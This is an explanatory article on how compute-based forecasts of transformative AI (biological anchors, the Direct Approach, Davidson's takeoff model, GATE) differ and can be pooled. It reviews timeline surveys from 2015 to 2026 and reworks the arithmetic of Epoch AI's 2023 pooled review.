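# Combining rival compute-based forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

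## The models to be combined and why their dates differ

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Since 2020, several researchers have tried to forecast its arrival by comparing the computing power that training it might take with the computing power that developers will probably have each year. The models share this structure, but their median arrival dates have ranged from 2029 to the early 2050s. Getting a single forecast requires choosing one model or combining them, and combining them involves several decisions.

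### What a forecast of this kind contains

Each model gives an arrival distribution rather than a single date. This is the probability, for every year, that TAI exists by then. The best known of the models is biological anchors. In 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarised its output as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The model's median, the year in which the probability reaches 50%, is 2052.

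The curve need not reach 100%. In the biological anchors model, 22% of the probability is on TAI arriving after 2100 or never, and the median doesn't show how large that remainder is. Some forecasters leave out this remainder. Until January 2024, Epoch AI rescaled the curve in the graphs of another model, the Direct Approach, so that it reached 100% by 2100. Those graphs showed when TAI would arrive if it arrives by 2100. If a curve reaches only 60% by 2100, the rescaled median is the year when the original curve reaches 30%, which may be decades before the original median. Two medians are therefore comparable only if both come from full curves or both from rescaled ones.

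### How computing power becomes a date

Training a modern AI system means adjusting a neural network through an enormous number of arithmetic steps, and researchers count those steps in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute model starts from a compute requirement, the amount that it assumes is enough to train TAI. Better algorithms get the same performance out of fewer steps, so the models measure progress in effective compute: computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, writes it as a product:

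effective compute in the largest training run = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The model's arrival year is the year in which this product reaches the requirement.

A rough calculation shows how much the forecast date depends on the growth rate of effective compute. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the median requirement in biological anchors as 10^35 FLOP, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains about 0.56 orders of magnitude a year and closes the gap in about 22 years, in 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it closes the gap in under 12 years, in 2032. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the early modellers expected roughly the slower rate, and Epoch later measured the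 faster one.

Errors in the requirement shift the date less than one might expect. At the slower rate, each order of magnitude takes about 1.8 years, so a requirement that is ten thousand times too high delays the date by about seven years. The calculation overstates growth in the later years because it assumes a steady rate, which cannot last. In Davidson's simplest version, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once developers can no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips that goes to the largest run.

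The modellers don't know the inputs exactly, so they give each one a range. The Direct Approach runs its model many times, drawing one value for every input in each run. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then. The spread of results reflects the modellers' uncertainty about the inputs, but not the possibility that the whole framework is wrong.

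### The models and their dates

Ajeya Cotra wrote the biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy in 2020. No one could measure how much computation it would take to train TAI, so she estimated it from comparisons with biology. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and another is all the computation evolution used to produce the human brain. Others estimate the computation needed to train a neural network the size of the brain or the genome. The estimates run from 10^24 FLOP at the bottom of the lifetime anchor to 10^52 at the top of the evolution anchor. Cotra weighted the anchors into one distribution and compared it with a forecast of better algorithms, cheaper hardware and higher spending. The median arrival date was about 2052 (Davidson quotes 2053).

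The Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch published in 2023, estimates the training compute requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. Scaling laws are measured regularities in how a language model's prediction errors shrink as developers increase its size and training data. The smaller the errors, the more text a judge has to read to tell the model's output from a human expert's. Epoch reasoned that AI able to produce passable science would be transformative, so it chose a length of text around that of a scientific paper and calculated the training compute a model would need to pass as a human expert over that length. Epoch's median guess is that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as a perfect statistical detector. A model whose writing must pass with humans for 5,300 tokens (word fragments) therefore has to pass with the perfect detector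 for only 100, which lowers the compute requirement.

Epoch AI regards the result as a soft upper bound, since someone may find a way to reach the same ability with less compute than imitating human text requires. To correct for this, it shrinks the requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP to 5/7 of its size on a logarithmic scale, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (2023), a comparison with the results of a forecasting tournament, reported a default median of 2036 and a 70% probability by 2050. In October 2023 Epoch raised its estimates of how fast spending grows and algorithms improve, and the default median is now 2029.

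Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model, also from 2023, keeps Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement but changes how effective compute grows. In biological anchors, effective compute follows set trends. Davidson uses standard models from growth economics to let spending and research respond to what AI can already do. Once AI can handle 20% of cognitive tasks, it begins to speed up the design of algorithms and chips, which brings the next 20% sooner. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. In his best-guess scenario, that increase takes about twelve years with human investment alone and about five with AI's help.

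The model's median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2043. AGI here means AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Open Philanthropy lists three reasons why this date is ten years earlier than the biological anchors median: a higher ceiling on spending, the speed-up from automated research, and the possibility of using huge amounts of computing power to run AI systems, beyond what goes into training them.

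Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is an economic model that simulates a world economy dividing its output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI. Computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. The user sets how much computing power full automation requires and how far below that level automation begins. With a requirement of 10^36 FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude, the automated share of tasks stays at its starting level up to 10^32 FLOP. Half of the remaining tasks are automated at 10^34 FLOP and all of them at 10^36.

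GATE has no headline date. Each run traces one path for one set of inputs, and Epoch AI supplies sets of low, middle and high values without assigning probabilities to the resulting paths. An optional setting makes the model's investors uncertain about which of several automation curves is true, but the true curve is always the one that ends in full automation. The nearest thing to a date is Epoch's finding that, even on conservative assumptions, the world economy can assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. This assumes that every task eventually becomes automatable. Epoch describes the outputs as conditional forecasts, not its own view of the future. With the default inputs, the simulated economy immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, which Epoch calls unrealistic. Someone could pool GATE with the other models by putting probabilities on its inputs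 and running it many times, but the resulting distribution would mostly reflect the judgment of whoever chose those probabilities.

| Model | Source of the compute requirement | What counts as arrival | Median when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Computation in brains and in evolution | TAI | About 2052 |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Scaling laws for language models | TAI | 2036 |
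| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Same as biological anchors | AI that could readily do about 100% of cognitive tasks | 2043 |
| GATE (2025) | Set by the user | No single event; a rising share of automated tasks | None |

Davidson's ten-year difference best isolates one cause of disagreement, because he held the compute requirement fixed. The Direct Approach differs from biological anchors in both its requirement and its newer data on spending and algorithms, so the sixteen years between their medians have no single explanation. But the move from 2036 to 2029 followed a revision of growth rates, which suggests that the pace of effective compute accounts for much of the spread.

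Current forecasts are mostly earlier than the published medians. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, places the central estimates of compute models and prediction markets in the 2030s. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives about 2030 with newer growth figures.

### Inside views, outside views and personal judgement

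All of these models take an inside view, meaning that they forecast from the workings of AI progress. An outside view instead forecasts from how often comparable things happen. Semi-informative priors, for instance, treat the decades of AI research so far as a run of failed attempts. The outside-view models that Epoch AI collected in 2023 all had medians after 2100, according to Epoch because they allow for futures in which TAI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. Compute models cannot easily represent the need for such breakthroughs. Davidson acknowledges that in his framework AGI comes from improving and scaling up current methods, and all algorithmic progress counts as a reduction in the compute required.

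A model-based forecast is the output of an explicit model with stated inputs, while an all-things-considered forecast is the final judgement of a person or group who has weighed the models along with everything else they know. Davidson publishes both for the length of takeoff, which he defines as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His simulation gives a 10% chance that takeoff lasts under 0.8 years and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 12.5. His own estimates for the same probabilities are 0.3 and 20 years, because he thinks the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability, which would shorten takeoff, and delays in training and deployment, which would lengthen it. Both medians are about three years.

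Cotra's forecast shifted more. In 2022 she gave a personal median of 2040, twelve years earlier than her model's original median. She had become more confident that scaling up current methods would be enough, but she had also lowered her bar for what counts as TAI. A reader who sees only the two dates would attribute the whole shift to faster progress.

### Why anyone merges them, and when merging fails

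A planner has to act on one set of probabilities. Suppose a government office must decide whether it needs a plan for TAI by 2030. Biological anchors puts the chance that TAI exists by then at 8%, while the Direct Approach, on its current default inputs, puts it at 57%. The two numbers would justify different budgets, and the office can't choose between them by track record, because TAI has not arrived and nobody can score forecasts of its date. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts and of independent validation among the main weaknesses of the field.

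Some of the inputs can now be checked against what happened, and the results are a good argument against trusting one model. Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computing power. She estimated algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, largely from one paper about image classifiers, and said she had spent the least time on that component. Astral Codex Ten, using Epoch's data, later put the figure at about 200%. Mostly because of that one input, Cotra's biological anchors model gave less than a 10% chance to transformative AI arriving as early as today's typical median forecast. A forecaster who had given some weight to other models would have been less affected by this error, provided those models did not share the input, but Davidson's model did.

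RAND's reviewers are wary of the whole exercise. They advise planners to stop debating precise probabilities and to prepare for plausible and consequential scenarios, as defence planners do. That is sound advice about which plans to prepare, but it helps less with deciding how much to spend on each, because that decision depends on some probability, stated or not.

Combining models does not resolve differences in what they forecast. Suppose one model gives a 60% chance by 2040 of AI that can do every cognitive task, and another gives a 20% chance by 2040 of an economy that AI has already transformed. The average, 40%, is not the probability of either event. The two models may not disagree, since a capability normally arrives years before its full effect on the economy. Forecast dates for such different events can be decades apart. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite,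 the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

The compute models are closer to one another than that, but some mismatch remains. The Direct Approach dates TAI to the year when enough effective compute exists to train it, although TAI is named for its effects after wide deployment. Davidson's milestone requires that AI could do the work, and his model ignores the lag before firms use it. Merging these curves gives, at best, a distribution for the year when sufficiently capable AI becomes possible to build. A planner concerned with unemployment or economic growth still has to add the delay before AI affects them.

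## Gathering the forecasts: reviews from 2015 to 2026

Merging forecasts of transformative AI starts with deciding which ones to collect. Several people have done this since 2015. Their conclusions depend a good deal on which forecasts they included, and few of them explain exactly how they derived a number from those forecasts.

### Before the compute models

Luke Muehlhauser (2015) wrote the review *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* for Open Philanthropy, which was then starting to look into risks from advanced AI. He did not search the literature. He had followed the small field since 2011 and thought he already knew where to find the best work. He relied heavily on AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about AI forecasts.

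He wanted to know when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. He defined it as a machine that can do 95% of existing occupations as well as a median worker, with at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Published forecasts rarely defined their target this precisely. They might have been about radically different things, so he saw no clear way to combine them.

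He trusted only one of the surveys, a poll of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answer gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. He excluded most of the others because their respondents were mainly not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had been polled only because they attended a particular conference. Such a strict rule guards against one kind of bias, but it left him with only one small sample of expert opinion.

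Muehlhauser's other evidence was an early form of today's compute models. Forecasters estimated the computing power of the human brain, then extrapolated hardware prices to find when a machine that powerful would become affordable. Depending on the assumptions, the answers ranged from "already" to 2087. Muehlhauser put very little weight on this method because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. All the adjustments for software difficulty that he had seen were guesses. Cotra's biological anchors model later used an estimated rate of algorithmic progress instead.

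The surveys and the hardware trends agreed quite closely, but he did not treat this as confirmation because the experts' answers may not have been independent of the trends. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had published well-known hardware extrapolations years earlier, which may have strongly influenced the experts.

He ended with a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years, and added that on another day he might just as easily have said 15 to 90. No formula connects the evidence to the interval. He also noticed that when he changed someone's mind about part of their reasoning, their overall date rarely moved, and he suspected the same was true of him. If he was right, a forecaster's stated reasons may not produce the date, which is a problem for a reviewer who weights forecasts by the quality of those reasons.

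About 70% of the 65 published forecasts reviewed in Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of futurists from the mailing lists of the 1990s, and people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had compiled the original list. The institute had also created the website that carried most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the futurists was its co-founder. Muehlhauser thought that searchers from machine-learning circles might have found a fairly different set of forecasts. He drew no strong conclusions from the pattern of dates.

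Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, started from this work but gave it little weight. He thought the survey respondents had answered without much thought. Their dates might also be too early if AI enthusiasts were more likely to reply, or too late if respondents were ignoring the field's rapid growth.

Karnofsky relied more on long discussions with three friends who were early-career researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they drew up a list of the core unsolved problems in AI. The list wasn't clearly long, and no item on it clearly required decades of trial and error. The group's combined estimates gave a probability of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. Karnofsky settled on the same figure and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put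 the probability at 1% or more.

He reached the 10% figure by elimination. Surveys, trends and advisers all had serious flaws, but he thought none of them supported a lower figure. This gives a minimum probability for one date but no median. Outsiders can't check the estimate because it rests on many undocumented conversations. He said he didn't expect the post to be highly convincing on this point.

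### Karnofsky's table of 2021

By 2021 Open Philanthropy had published its own technical reports, including the one on biological anchors. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, published that September, summarised nine pieces of work in one table and gave his overall forecast of a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

Of the nine, Karnofsky used only an expert survey and biological anchors as probability estimates. He filed the rest under the "burden of proof", meaning how sceptical a person should be before looking at the details of AI. These include semi-informative priors, an outside-view model, even though it gives probabilities by date. He mainly took from it that an early arrival shouldn't be very surprising, because the field is young and investment is rising fast. They also include David Roodman's model of long-run economic growth,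 which projects the past forward and implies explosive growth, defined as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year, by some point between 2043 and 2065.

He stated no weights, but some arithmetic on his three dated sources shows where weights would matter.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Biological anchors | Over 10% | A little over 50% | About 80% |
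| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's conclusion | Over 10% | About 50% | About two thirds |

The three sources give similar probabilities for 2036, so almost any weighting supports "more than 10%". For 2100 they range from 20% to 80%, so the average depends on how much weight one gives the outside view, semi-informative priors. Giving it 15% and splitting the rest equally produces 67% by 2100 and about 45% by 2060, close to what Karnofsky wrote. Equal weights on all three would give 57% and about 38%.

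In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022), Simon and Vasco made a fuller numerical check. They found that only these three of the nine pieces gave probabilities for particular years. They fitted a curve to each source's figures for 2036 and 2100, then averaged the curves, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Biological anchors received 65% of the weight, the survey 30% and semi-informative priors 5%. The combined forecast gave a 19% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 39% by 2060 and 74% by 2100, and they judged Karnofsky's forecast reasonable.

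The check is weaker than it sounds, because their individual and combined curves put the chance of arrival by 2100 anywhere from 18% to 80%, so most forecasts would have passed. None of the curves goes above 42% for 2060, while Karnofsky said 50%. Part of that gap comes from the fitting, since the survey gives 49% by 2060 and the curve fitted to it gives 41%.

Inverse-variance weighting is also an odd choice here. It suits repeated measurements of one quantity, where noisier instruments should count for less. Semi-informative priors has a wide curve because the model gives a large chance that transformative AI won't arrive this century. It gets a weight of only 5% because of that width, whether or not its assumptions are right. A narrow forecast that was badly wrong would have received most of the weight.

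Simon and Vasco also pointed out that six of the nine pieces were Open Philanthropy's own analyses, which Karnofsky had disclosed. They asked him to state his weights and wondered whether he had missed forecasting work in Chinese. Outside experts had reviewed most of the reports, but a reviewer of one report has little reason to check what it shares with the others. For example, much of Roodman's analysis reappears in a later Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth, and the table lists both. Karnofsky agreed with critics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. He still thought it wrong to wait for a mature field of experts, partly because when more people take an idea seriously, it attracts more people who might refute it.

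Other reviewers then used his forecast as a source. He had said his best guesses were similar to those of the biological anchors model, so anyone who pools his forecast with that model partly counts the model twice. Epoch AI's 2023 review included both, but in separate pools, one for models and one for personal and group judgements.

### Expert groups instead of models

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which Benjamin Todd wrote in 2025 for the careers-advice organisation and later updated with figures from February 2026, contains no explicit model at all. It compares five groups of people:

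- the heads of AI companies;
- researchers who have published AI papers;
- users of the forecasting platform Metaculus;
- superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting near-term events, who took part in a 2022 tournament;
- Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who have engaged more deeply with AI.

Todd includes surveys of biased groups, which Muehlhauser had thrown out, and describes the bias. He counts company heads, even though they have money to raise, because they see the next generation of systems first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. He guesses that their forecasts are too early, but perhaps only by a few years. The published researchers are less self-selected, but in 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code only by about 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The superforecasters made predictions about the growth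 of training compute that have already failed.

He puts some weight on every group and concludes that experts regard AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility, while many expect it much later. The groups reach a 25% probability of AGI in years ranging from 2026 to 2048. The median year is 2029 and the mean is 2033, which falls to 2029 without the superforecasters. These are crude summaries, since the groups define AGI differently, but they show how much a single outlier can matter when nobody has fixed the weights. His verbal conclusion is compatible with all of these summaries, so a planner who needs a probability for 2030 can't get one from it.

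Todd defends acting on such a loose conclusion with an analogy. If 30% of experts say your plane will explode and 70% say it won't, the lack of consensus is no reason to do nothing. Karnofsky reasoned similarly in 2016, and both arguments work for deciding whether a risk is large enough to deserve attention.

The age of the forecasts is also a problem. The tournament dates from 2022, the researchers' survey and Samotsvety's forecast from 2023, and the newest Metaculus figures from 2026. Todd expects that the researchers would give earlier dates if asked again. But the Metaculus date moved later by two years over the year to February 2026, so a reader can't assume that every old forecast should be earlier. The summary table on the page still shows the January 2025 figure for Metaculus. The five groups also aren't fully separate, because Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results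 on Metaculus, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch's 2023 review came out before the Direct Approach and Davidson's takeoff model, and 80,000 Hours covers only expert opinion. RAND's 2026 review discusses compute models, but none of these reviews pools the Direct Approach or Davidson's model with biological anchors, so anyone who wants a combined distribution has to build it.

| Year | Reviewer | Step from sources to conclusion | Treatment of overlap |
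|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Muehlhauser | Judgement, ending in a wide interval | Doubts that surveys and hardware trends are independent |
| 2016 | Karnofsky | Elimination of figures below 10% | No adjustment |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | Judgement, with no stated weights | Disclosure that many reports are Open Philanthropy's |
| 2023 | Epoch AI | Numerical pooling with stated weights | Separate pools for models and judgements |
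| 2025–26 | 80,000 Hours | Judgement, with some weight on every group | No adjustment |

### What an entry requirement does

Pooling forecasts numerically requires a probability for every year from every source. Epoch AI therefore included only forecasts that were explained in fair detail and easy to summarise as probabilities. This excluded Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates, because he had explained his forecasts in less detail. It also excluded Roodman's influential model, which makes no explicit forecast of AI. Karnofsky could include Roodman's model because a table written in prose can give a range of years.

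Excluding Roodman's model can change the pooled forecast. On Epoch's figures, an equal-weight pool of biological anchors and semi-informative priors gives a 29% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 49% by 2100. Suppose a reviewer adds Roodman's model with equal weight and reads its range as the middle half of a distribution, with 25% by 2043 and 75% by 2065. The pool then rises to about 33% by 2050 and at least 58% by 2100. But the reviewer has invented that distribution. Roodman's range is about explosive growth, which AI might not cause, and doesn't specify the probability of dates outside it. Leaving the model out avoids inventing a distribution but gives zero weight to evidence that Karnofsky thought relevant.

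A review may also alter the forecasts it includes. Karnofsky had given probabilities for three dates, 2036, 2060 and 2100. Epoch AI needed a full curve, so it fitted one through his figures for 2060 and 2100 and ignored the one for 2036. The curve gives a 24% chance by 2030, although he had said only that the chance by 2036 was more than 10%. Epoch warned readers that the curve would miss important aspects of his beliefs.

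The requirement also excludes sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, prominent AI researchers who have argued against early dates without offering their own. Among people who do give dates, those with early ones may be more likely to publish, as Katja Grace of AI Impacts suspected from the forecasts Muehlhauser reviewed. Dropping Roodman and Kokotajlo probably makes the pooled forecast later, while leaving out sceptics who give no dates makes it earlier, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

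## Epoch's 2023 review, step by step

Epoch AI published the weights, the method and most of the inputs for its review, so readers can recalculate the results. *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) pooled five models into an arrival distribution with a median of 2089, and five personal or group judgements into another with a median of 2045. Recalculating gives slightly different results for the models, mostly because Epoch fitted smooth curves to a few published numbers before pooling them.

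### The procedure

1. The authors sorted the forecasts into two groups, one for explicit models and one for the judgements of people or groups.
2. They fitted a gamma curve to each forecast. Gamma curves are a family of arrival distributions with two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. Each starts at 0% in the present and eventually reaches 100%.
3. Eight members of Epoch's staff weighted the forecasts. A model's weight reflected how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. A judgement's weight reflected how likely they thought the forecaster was to be well calibrated on this question. The staff often disagreed, and the final weight is their average.
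4. They pooled the curves year by year, with a linear pool for the models and a logarithmic pool for the judgements, because they saw the models as rival sets of assumptions and the judgements as summaries of all the evidence.

For the models, the fourth step is a weighted sum:

P(TAI by a year) = P(model 1's assumptions) × P(TAI by that year, given model 1's assumptions) + the same term for each other model

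The weights stand in for the probabilities of the assumptions.

Epoch AI calls the models "prior-forming" and the judgements "posterior-forming". A prior is what someone believes before seeing some evidence, and a posterior is what they believe afterwards. The labels fit only loosely. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), explains that its model produces a prior that further evidence can update. But the biological anchors model already includes evidence on hardware prices, spending and algorithms, and the review still pools it with the semi-informative priors model as an alternative.

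### The five models

| Model | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
| Insights | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Pool, as printed | | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
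| Pool, recalculated from the rows above | | 6% | 29% | 51% | About 2096 |

Biological anchors is the only model here that compares the compute needed to train TAI with the compute available. Semi-informative priors, phase transitions and insights are outside-view models, and together they have 47% of the weight.

The phase transitions model comes from an essay submitted to a forecasting contest, Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI*. It builds on the work of Robin Hanson, who described economic history as a series of phases, each with its own growth rate. The world economy doubled about 8.9 times while people lived by foraging, about 7.5 times under farming, and has doubled about 10 times so far under industry. The essay treats the number of doublings in a phase as a random draw and asks when the industrial phase will end. One can reproduce its preferred version, in which the draws follow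 an exponential distribution, with a short formula:

P(phase ends within d more doublings) = 1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + d))²

The 26.4 is the sum of 8.9, 7.5 and 10. For two more doublings the formula gives 14%, as in the essay. If the economy grows by 3% a year, it doubles 1.15 times by 2050 and 3.3 times by 2100, and the formula gives 8% and 21%, as in the table.

This suggests that the row in the table gives the probability of a new growth phase from any cause. The essay puts only 65% on AI being the cause of a transition in the next hundred years or so, which would lower the 21% to about 14%. It treats the difference as minor because AGI would probably follow soon after any such transition. The choice of distribution matters more. The essay also tries a Pareto distribution, which allows for much longer phases and, on the same reasoning, gives only about 7% by 2100. It prefers the exponential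 because the Pareto leaves a real chance of thousands of doublings, which may be physically impossible.

The Median Group's insights model assumes that AI needs a certain number of fundamental discoveries. It estimates what share of them researchers have already made and extrapolates the pace since 1945 in a straight line. It counts only discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, an influential neural network design. The forum post *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* defines an insight as an advance that improves capability without using more resources. The model therefore leaves out growth in computing power, which drives every compute-based forecast. The pace of discovery could slow if researchers found the easy insights first, or speed up if a larger field finds new ones faster.

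Whole brain emulation means scanning a human brain and running it as a computer program. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulates 100,000 scenarios. Each scenario draws a level of detail that the simulation needs, a budget between a million and a billion dollars, a path for the price of computing, and dates for the necessary advances in scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrives once computing, scanning and neuroscience are all good enough. Among the scenarios in which it arrives, half have it before 2064. In 20% of all scenarios, computers never become good enough, and that share rises to 51% with a different set of historical hardware data.

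Only 80% of the model's runs ever succeed, so Epoch's figure of 88% by 2100 must leave out the failed runs. Including them would lower the figure to about 70%. Because the model's weight is 0.03, this would change the pooled forecast by only half a percentage point. Epoch's staff gave the model a low weight because current AI progress has little to do with brain emulation and because the model's projections of computing power had not held up.

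Daniel Eth raised a more basic objection in the comments on Sevilla's forum post *Literature review of TAI timelines* (2023). Brain emulation is a separate route to TAI, so its probability should add to the others instead of being averaged with them. Suppose machine learning has a 47% chance of producing TAI by 2050, emulation has a 25% chance, and the two are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or about 60%, while any weighted average of the two is below 47%. Sevilla replied that many of the other models, such as the outside-view ones, implicitly include emulation. That is a fair answer for models that don't specify how TAI arises, but not for biological anchors, which is about the cost of training.

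### Redoing the sums

The sum for 2050, in percentage points, multiplies each model's weight by its probability:

0.50 × 47 + 0.28 × 11 + 0.16 × 8 + 0.03 × 8 + 0.03 × 25 = 28.9

The printed figure is 27%. The same sum gives 51.1% for 2100, against a printed 54%, and 6.3% for 2030, against a printed 8%. The errors go in both directions, so rounding or a uniformly wrong weight can't easily explain them.

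The review's method appendix explains that the pooled row combines the fitted curves, whereas the rows for individual models mostly show published values. A gamma curve can't pass exactly through the biological anchors values of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The least-squares fit gives about 12%, 43% and 81%. With those fitted values and the printed weights, the pool comes to about 8%, 27% and 53%, within a percentage point of the printed row.

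The remaining percentage point may come from the weights. Averaging the eight staff members' published weights gives 0.52 for biological anchors and 0.14 for phase transitions, while the review lists 0.50 and 0.16. Using the recalculated averages with the fitted curve raises the figure for 2100 to 54%. This isn't conclusive, because the small differences between the other models' published values and their fitted curves could have the same effect.

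An error of three percentage points at 2100 moves the median by years, because the pooled curve is nearly flat at the end of the century, gaining about 0.3 points a year. Calculated from the published values, the curve crosses 50% in about 2096, seven years later than the printed median. The judgement pool can be reproduced more closely. A logarithmic pool of the published rows gives 24%, 57% and 88%, and the review has 25%, 57% and 88%.

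| Judgement | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Pool, as printed | | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

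This agreement is partly an illusion, because the curve-fitting had already changed some of the rows.

### What the gamma curve does to a forecast

Karnofsky's row is the clearest case, because Epoch left his figure for 2036 out of the fit. An early version of the review included it as exactly 10%, although he said "more than 10%". A reader pointed out that this understated his view, and Epoch then fitted the curve only to his estimates of 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100.

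A gamma curve can match any two such points exactly, but those points then determine the rest of the curve. Karnofsky's probability rises by 50 points in the first four decades and by only 17 in the next four. A gamma curve that slows down so much after its median has to rise fastest at the start. The fitted curve reaches 10% by 2024, a year after the review came out, and 24% by 2030. Reproducing the fit gives about 32% by 2036, three times the 10% minimum he had stated. He said "more than" 10%, so 32% doesn't strictly contradict him, but someone who believed 32% would not describe it that way.

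Restoring Karnofsky's 2036 figure would have lowered the probabilities for the early years but distorted the later ones. The gamma curve closest to his 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 67% by 2100 gives roughly 15%, 42% and 71%, which moves his median from 2060 to the late 2060s. The pooled judgement would change little because his weight is 0.12. If his probability for 2030 were 7% instead of 24%, the pooled judgement for 2030 would fall from 24% to 21%.

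The fit for Samotsvety matters more, because that forecast has the largest weight among the judgements. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) lists the eight forecasters' answers. Their plain average is a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, reaching 90% by 2164. Epoch's fit gives 28%, 60% and 89% for the same years, reaching 90% by 2104. The averaging rule doesn't explain the difference, because Yagudin and colleagues also pooled the answers by geometric mean of odds, the rule Epoch used, and got 30%, 63% and 82%.

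The difference comes from fitting a curve to each forecaster before averaging, as Atkinson described in the comment on the group's post where he shared his notebook. Two of the eight forecasters put the chance that AGI ever arrives at only 80–90%, because a catastrophe might prevent it. One of them gave 75% by 2050 and only 78% by 2100. A gamma curve can't level off below 100%, so the fit treats the probability that AGI never arrives as probability that it arrives eventually. Using 82% for Samotsvety would lower the pooled judgement for 2100 from 88% to 85%.

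Epoch took the fitting procedure from AI Impacts' 2022 survey of AI researchers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested it on the survey's next edition, where each respondent gave three points. He found that when the gamma curve could not match all three, it often passed through two and badly missed the third, which was always the lowest or highest. One respondent put the probability at 90% within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

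The procedure's measure of error is partly at fault. It minimises the squared difference in probability, so it treats a gap between 90% and 95% the same as one between 50% and 55%, although the first is a much larger change in odds. Adamczewski recommends a measure that penalises misses near 0% and 100% more heavily or, better still, flexible curves that pass through every point. Neither made much difference to the survey's combined result. He could not fully explain why, but suggested that most of the fits were acceptable. We can't assume the same for Epoch's review, which pools only five forecasts at a time and gives two of them 40% or more of the weight in their groups.

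### Why the medians are 44 years apart

Most of the gap comes from the outside-view models. Their combined weight is 0.47, but none of them gives TAI more than a 21% chance by 2100, so together they add only about 9 points to the pooled probability by then. Brain emulation adds another 2 or 3. For the pool to reach 50%, biological anchors has to add almost 40 points, and since its weight is 0.50, its own probability must be close to 80%. The median of 2089 is therefore roughly the year by which biological anchors gives TAI a probability of nearly 80%, and it has little to do with when any single model reaches 50%.

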